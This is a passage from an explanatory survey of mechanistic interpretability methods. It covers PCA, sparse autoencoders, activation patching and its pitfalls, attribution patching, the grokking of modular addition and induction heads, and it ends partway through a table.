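QK attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at those positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Many recent models also rotate the queries and keys according to position, so the score depends partly on position, which the contents of the residual stream do not explain.

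A list of contributions for one example also does not give a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Both the attention patterns and the attributions suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. They had to test each year in turn to find that the head stops attending strongly after 1986.

### Principal component analysis

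Researchers often want to see how a whole collection of activations is arranged, but nobody can plot 768 dimensions. Principal component analysis, or PCA, picks out a few directions to plot, starting from the covariance matrix of activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with average $\bar h$:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top, \qquad w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\; w^\top C\, w$$

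The first principal component, $w_1$, is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first two usually includes the percentage of the total variance they retain.

That percentage does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the plot retains. Take activations with two independent coordinates, $h^{(1)}$ with variance 9 and $h^{(2)}$ with variance 1, in a model whose output is $y = 5h^{(2)}$. Then

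$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{9}{9+1} = 90\%$$

The first component keeps 90% of the variance. But if we reduce every activation to that component, the second coordinate is always at its average, so the output is the same for every input. PCA never uses the output, so it doesn't measure how either coordinate affects it. A probe trained to predict *y* would pick out the second coordinate.

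Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. The head that links the tokens of a year also links the parts of long words and connects one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for these three behaviours. This matched the attention patterns the researchers had seen and made them fairly confident that the head has three unrelated functions. They note that clusters could still differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. Another head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions, produced one continuous cloud. This did not settle whether that head has one behaviour or several, because behaviours can differ in dimensions that the plot leaves out.

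PCA can also produce waves from smooth data that contain no oscillation, as Maxwell Shinn (2023) showed in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*. If the data are many noisy curves in which nearby points have similar values, and the similarity between two points depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components come out close to sine waves, with the slowest first. Plotting one component against another can then produce an arc or a loop. Shinn's examples come from neuroscience, but activations that change gradually along a text could produce the same shapes. Cross-validation does not detect the problem, since held-out data are smooth in the same way. A better check is to run PCA on artificial data that are equally smooth but otherwise random.

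Even a reduction that preserves the model's behaviour on familiar inputs may not preserve it on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets, then simplified their internal vectors with dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions matched the original models closely on inputs like those in training, but less well on inputs with new structures or deeper nesting, where they sometimes failed when the original succeeded and sometimes did better. An explanation based on the simplified version could therefore be wrong about how the original handles such inputs.

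### Maps of neighbours

Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, can bend and stretch the data to fit it onto a page. t-SNE converts the distances between activations into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to reproduce those probabilities. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and draws the resulting network. Both are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so they can reveal groups that would overlap in a PCA plot.

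The distances between groups, and the groups' sizes and densities, are much less reliable. Some distortion is unavoidable because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, while in 768 dimensions 769 points can. *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) found severe distortions of both local and global structure in the plots biologists use to sort cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter also wrote a program that arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant, and this picture preserved properties of the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

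A cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a reason to check whether the groups also differ in the original activations. Unlike principal components, the axes of these plots do not correspond to fixed directions that researchers can intervene on.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation with more numbers than it had, rather than fewer, and most of them are zero. SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If only a few properties are present at a time, an SAE may be able to recover them separately. For example, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and researchers have trained SAEs on them with eight times as many features.

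An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the feature directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)+b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\, f + b$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes large activities, which pushes many of them to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions, usually fixed at length one so that the SAE can't reduce the second term by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest activities. After training, researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

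Features can reveal structure that PCA misses. For the multiple-choice head whose activations formed a cloud, Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features from a related method. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the head matched a feature for relevant content in the context with a feature for being about to produce that content. The features differed between tasks and were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped the relevant-content features close together. Their best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples.

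An SAE's training loss does not depend on what the model does next. Its reconstruction term is squared error, which PCA also minimises for a given number of components. In the example with variances 9 and 1, omitting the first coordinate adds nine times as much error as omitting the second, although only the second affects the output. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while leaving out something that affects the output. Whatever it omits goes into an error term that researchers cannot interpret. When Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how Claude identifies the right answer to a multiple-choice question, error terms hid much of the earlier computation.

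PCA gives the same components on every run with the same data (apart from their signs, if no two variances are equal), but an SAE can give a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable than those trained with the penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

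Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs of TopK SAEs. The two results are not directly comparable, because one is based on how many features have a close match and the other on the average similarity of all matched pairs. A feature missing from a second run may still correspond to something real, since each dictionary may capture a different part of a larger set. But if a mechanistic claim depends on a particular feature, it is worth checking that it appears again with another seed. Barez and colleagues list other problems with SAEs, including features that never activate, duplicates, and general features that split into narrower ones.

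Researchers turned to SAEs partly because they believed single neurons were too tangled to yield small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned this by testing subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons or SAE features by estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average values. With a good circuit, the model keeps its preference when everything else is set to its average, and loses it when the circuit itself is set to its average.

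Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after it projects its neurons back into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' values before that projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful in a way that the output's coordinates are not. When they also used a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect results, and neurons did as well as SAE features. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, also found no advantage for SAE features over the plain dimensions of an activation.

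Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error and do not change when someone trains a new dictionary. But Arora and colleagues' test counted how many units a circuit needs, not how easy those units are to understand. A circuit of 200 neurons is hard to interpret if many of them respond to unrelated things, like the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars.

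## What does patching show, and when does it mislead?

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. In the Mary and John example, the researcher first runs the clean sentence, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and saves the activations. She then runs a corrupted sentence, a nearly identical one with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". Finally, she repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation, such as one head's output at the final "to", with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

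The researcher then measures how far the output has moved towards the clean answer. Suppose the logit difference (Mary minus John) is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

so this one activation restores three-quarters of the gap. Barez and colleagues warn that the score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same output. A modest score can also be misleading. If a patch merely disrupts the corrupted run until the two names tie, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is 0.25, although the patch has carried over nothing about Mary. It helps to check whether Mary's logit rose or John's only fell.

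Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with the person but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

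A researcher can use this by choosing what the corruption changes. The S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit might carry the repeated name or its position, and the corrupted sentence above changes both. In "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", the repeated name is different but its first occurrence is still the fourth word. A head that carried only the position would have the same output as in the clean run, so patching it would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this for exploring what a component tracks. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend inputs that vary everything the circuit should handle.

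### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call patching clean activations into a corrupted run denoising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

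The two can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose components A and B feed into C, which determines the output, and all three have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching only A gives:

| How C combines A and B | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0, so nothing is restored | C falls to 0, so the behaviour breaks |
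| C = A OR B | C rises to 1, so the behaviour returns | C stays at 1, so nothing breaks |

If C is an AND gate with inputs A and B, denoising one component at a time finds only C, while noising finds all three. With an OR gate, the results are reversed. A null result in one direction therefore does not show that a component is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, states that if the patched output is unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That inference fails for an AND gate, because denoising A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A supplies one of C's two inputs.

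It is also easy to read too much into a perfect recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted inputs are random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The neuron is sufficient in this test, but an explanation based only on it would leave out most of the mechanism.

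### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers can also ablate a component, which removes its contribution instead of transferring one from a chosen input. They can set its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resample ablation, also called noising).

These replacements can have very different effects. Suppose that along some direction, a head writes 9 when the first name is repeated and 11 when the second is. In a sentence where the value is 11, zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation with 10, and resampling from a first-name sentence with 9. Later layers may depend on the value being near 10, so zero ablation could damage the output even if the model never used the difference between 9 and 11. Mean ablation avoids most of that damage, but it inserts a value the head never produces. Resampling inserts a value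 the head does produce, although it may still be inconsistent with activations from the original sentence. If the other sentence also repeats the second name, resampling leaves the value unchanged.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between chosen inputs, partly because it tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. But researchers can use ablation to answer a broader question, because replacing a head's output with zero removes everything the head contributes, including anything it does in both the clean and the corrupted sentence.

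A fourth option adds random noise to the word vectors at the start of the clean sentence, so the researcher doesn't have to write a corrupted one. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to locate factual knowledge in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the results are very sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less than in the original study, the model can still recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared corruptions and output metrics on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that both choices could change the interpretation. It recommended replacing words with comparable ones, as in the Mary and John example. It also found tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into behaviour outside its normal range.

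### Paths between components

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it, so the change in the output does not show which path the effect took. Suppose head A affects the output and head B reads from A. A's whole effect might pass through B, or A might write to the output directly while B only amplifies or dampens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two cases can look identical when researchers patch whole components.

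Path patching distinguishes them by changing what one component receives from another. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract A's clean contribution from B's input and add the corrupted one:

$$x_B' = x_B - a_A^{\text{clean}} + a_A^{\text{corrupted}}$$

B receives this altered input, while every other component still receives A's clean output. If the logit difference falls, the connection from A to B matters. The researcher can test the direct route in the same way by altering A's contribution only where the model computes the logits.

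Wang and colleagues used this form of patching, which provides evidence about the steps in a mechanistic claim as well as the components. In their account, the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name mover heads. If that is right, corrupting the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name mover heads' queries should do much of the damage that corrupting the S-inhibition heads does.

The disadvantage is the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but a standard graph of its connections has 32,491 edges. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a 2023 method, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. Barez and colleagues note that the result depends on the threshold and on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, so the compute required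 grows quickly in larger models.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating what patching would do. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, shows how sensitive the output metric *M* is to a small change in every activation at once. If patching would change an activation from *a* to *a* + δ, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

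where Δ is the true effect. This is a first-order approximation, because it assumes that *M* keeps changing at the same rate all the way from *a* to *a* + δ. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every edge. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small in 1.6 seconds.

The assumption fails when a later part of the network responds nonlinearly, as attention does. Suppose a later head divides its attention between Mary and John, and Mary's score is 6 points higher, which gives her 99.8% of the attention. Patching an earlier head would lower her score by 8 points and reduce her share to 11.9%, a fall of about 88 percentage points. But the slope of her share at 99.8% is only 0.0025 per point of score, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0025 × 8 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A researcher ranking heads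 by this estimate would discard the earlier head, even though patching it moves most of the later head's attention from Mary to John.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinearity in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network differed from the component's own curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Some earlier fixes used only the component's own curvature. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates this way, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

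Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of *M* and describes how the slope changes. It would be enormous for a real model, but the formula uses only its product with δ, which takes one extra backward pass. If δ is large, even this quadratic approximation can be inaccurate. The researcher can then divide the patch into smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each.

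In the attention example, the correction raises the predicted fall from 0.02 to 0.10, still far below 0.88. With five steps, the prediction is 0.92. The number of steps also affects Zhang and Wang's results on real models. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks were choosing the right name, completing a fact, and completing "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year.

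| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Pythia 410M, the single-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for it. On facts, even the five-step version left most of the error. Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but those figures are medians over all heads, many of which barely affect the output. The error often fell much less for the heads that affect it most.

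The correction can still change which heads end up in a circuit. L4H11, a head in Wang and colleagues' circuit, had the seventh-largest effect in GPT-2 small on the names task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th. The corrected top 20 included all 20 heads that patching itself had ranked highest, while attribution patching alone had found 19 of them.

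Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. For L4H11, the ratio is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia 410M, 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half exceeded this threshold. But so did 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which components to check than for deciding which estimates to reject. For GPT-2 small on the names task, correcting only components with a ratio of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

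The main alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between *a* and *a* + δ. With the same compute, it was about as accurate as the five-step correction on seven of nine tasks and slightly less accurate on the other two. But applying it to each head separately in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task, while the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. Zhang and Wang did not test models above 9 billion parameters.

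### When later components compensate

Better estimates of patching results cannot fix problems with patching itself, such as self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated a name mover head, other heads that normally contributed little began to copy the right name. They called these heads backup name movers.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that the backup restored about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. If a head normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference, removing it would then lower the difference by only 0.3. That drop is usually large enough to notice, but a researcher who took 0.3 as the head's normal contribution would underestimate it by 70%.

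The original head and its backup resemble an OR gate, so noising either one alone can have little effect. Ablating both would show that the model needs at least one of them, but the researcher has to know or guess which heads to group. Path patching can help when a head writes directly to the output. If the researcher corrupts only that direct route, later heads still receive the clean signal and so do not compensate. In the example, the logit difference would fall by the full 1.0, rather than the 0.3 seen with ordinary ablation, and the gap between the two would show how much the other heads had compensated.

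Dropout is one possible cause of self-repair. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks that have backups. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, but researchers have also found self-repair in models trained without it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups are hard to fit into the usual definition of a circuit. A backup head contributes little to the normal computation, but an explanation that omits it will wrongly predict what happens when the main head fails.

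### Patching a single direction

Self-repair can hide a component that matters. Patching one direction in an activation can produce the opposite error, an effect from something the model was not using. Researchers patch directions because a whole head or layer may carry several kinds of information. If **v** is a direction of length one, they take the activation's position along **v** from input A and leave the rest of input B's activation unchanged:

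$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

They often find **v** with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction where patching best changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't store the relevant information along **v**.

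A made-up case with two coordinates shows why. Suppose the activation is (4, 0) on input A and (−4, 0) on input B, and later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both inputs. Patching the whole activation from A into B therefore does nothing. But if the researcher patches along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is

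$$h_B' = \begin{pmatrix}-4\\0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{8}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

Later layers now receive a 4, a value that neither input produced. The disconnected coordinate determined how much the patch changed the dormant coordinate. DAS could select this diagonal because it searches for a direction that changes the output.

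Using DAS on the names task, Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a GPT-2 small MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. The direction seemed to encode the position of a name, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP layer increased the difference by 8%.

MLPs are especially vulnerable because they have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that when one component passes information about a property to another, most MLPs between them will contain an illusory direction for that property.

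The same problem may explain why editing a fact can work even in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found. Such an edit changes a model's answer about, for instance, the location of a landmark by making a small change to one weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit may also work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

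Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on DAS, dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a researcher who applied it strictly could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the work with advancing the field.

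The definition is open to this objection because the same arithmetic can be described another way. In the two-coordinate example, the inputs also differ along the other diagonal, $w = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Later layers read a value proportional to the position along **v** minus the position along **w**. These positions are equal on both inputs, so they cancel. One could therefore say that the model represents the property along two directions whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch prevents this by changing only one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they find it implausible that almost every relevant MLP would contain a real pair of this kind. Under either description, the patch produces an effect that the layer does not have when the model processes these inputs normally.

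Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation is a useful check, but it does not settle every case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. A small patch does not rule out an illusion either, because patching along one direction never changes the activation more than replacing all of it would.

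Makelov and colleagues accepted that direction because they had evidence beyond the patch's effect on the model's answer. The direction lies in the residual stream, which they argue is less prone to the illusion than an MLP's neurons. Earlier circuit analysis had indicated where the model should represent a name's position, and they ran further experiments on how the model used the direction.

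## How were the methods combined to explain small models?

Researchers can check more of an explanation when the network is smaller. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Their network added modulo 113, so there were only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and they could test every one.

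The model was trained on 30% of the sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it solved nearly all of the others too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Finding the waves

The researchers first looked for patterns in the weights. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and learns a vector for it. Plotting any one entry of that vector against the numbers 0 to 112 gives a curve, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies contributed substantially to the vectors. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, and five of the six frequencies appeared in the logits.

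Smooth data can produce meaningless waves, as Shinn showed for principal component analysis. That is unlikely here because the vectors are not smooth, with consecutive numbers more than 110 degrees apart at four of the five frequencies. But periodic weights show only that the network could be using waves, and Nanda and colleagues called this evidence suggestive.

What the waves suggested was an algorithm. If the network stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle, it can add two numbers by adding their angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

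$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Each cosine in the last line peaks when *c* is the right answer.

On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so adding 8 and 7 means adding angles of 240° and 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the angle is 90°, or three o'clock. The score for 3 is 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.866, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding a second wave, with 150° per hour, raises the score for 3 to 2 and lowers the scores for 2 and 4 to 0. The next-best answers are now 1 and 5, which each score 1. With 113 numbers and a single wave, the next-best answers would score 0.998, which explains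 why a network would benefit from several waves.

### Testing the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the weights carry out these steps. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted function of *a* + *b* explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. For one direction, the fitted coefficients were 44.6 for the product of cosines and −43.6 for the product of sines, close to the equal and opposite values that the identity requires.

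Finally, they replaced or deleted parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly harmed performance, while deleting any other frequency did not harm it. They also found that a formula using waves of a single frequency closely fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
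| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Delete the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network without those directions did worse than guessing. Keeping only what the algorithm needs lowered the loss, which suggests that the rest was noise.

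Each method supplied something the others could not. If the researchers had looked only at the number vectors, they would have included a sixth frequency that the later steps hardly use. If they had only ablated neurons, they would probably have missed the frequencies, because each one involves dozens of neurons. But the ablations showed that the model used the waves.

Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers decide what to measure during training. They deleted the five frequencies from the logits at intermediate stages and found that this began to harm performance on the training sums after about 1,400 passes, so the network was already building the general method long before it could solve new sums. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

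Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, an unsigned online assessment of published claims, gives this result its highest verdict, "validated (within scope)", and describes every weight matrix as explained. That is a little generous, since 79 neurons did not fit the formula well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical groups, such as groups of permutations.

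### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can both store numbers on circles but add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had every attention weight fixed at the same value. Both solved the task, and principal component analysis of their number vectors showed circles in both.

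The standard network used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. This algorithm requires multiplying values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies values from the input by weights that also depend on the input. With fixed attention, the network used a different algorithm, called the pizza, which starts by averaging the two points.

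The average of the points for 8 and 7 on the clock face is at (−0.68, −0.68), at an angle of 225°. Doubling the angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or three o'clock. The average for 1 and 2 is at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling that also gives 90°. A network can double an angle without multiplication because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and its neurons can easily compute absolute values.

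The weakness of the pizza is pairs of opposite numbers. The averages for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the logits show the same difference:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor lowers the pizza algorithm's logit for the correct answer when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with "distance irrelevance". They took the correct answer's logit for every sum, calculated its standard deviation among sums with the same *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation across all sums. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on *a* − *b*. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

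They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each number's vector, as measured by its gradients. The pizza algorithm averages the two vectors first, so changing either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for the two vectors was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one.

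A researcher could not have distinguished these networks by their circles or their accuracy, and a formula's good fit might not have been enough either. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained 75%. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have taken that result as partial support for it.

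Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the learned attention a network kept. Networks with circular number vectors switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular number vectors, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the team left these networks' algorithms for future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for a more abstract description that would cover the different solutions.

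### Induction heads

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called this in-context learning and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The paper proposed that most in-context learning comes from a single mechanism.

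Elhage and colleagues had found the mechanism earlier by analysing the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and each word is one token, the position of "Dursley" then holds the information that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

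Nobody could analyse the weights of large models with MLPs in the same way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise that token's logit. They included the second condition because the attention pattern alone would not show copying, and they used random tokens because a model might predict the next word of ordinary text from memory. They then collected six kinds of evidence from 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

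- **Timing.** In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never improved much.
- **Changed architecture.** The researchers let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, so that one layer was enough to form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner.
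- **Ablation.** In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.
- **Abstract examples.** In a large model, some heads that met the definition also matched words across languages or recognised patterns such as "a month followed by an animal".
- **Weights.** In small models, the weights explain how the heads copy, and copying has to help with repeated text.
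- **Continuity.** Large and small models gave similar measurements throughout.

Olsson and colleagues rated each kind of evidence for two claims. In each cell below, the first rating is for the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, and the second for the claim that they contribute *most* of it.

| Evidence | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
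| Timing | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
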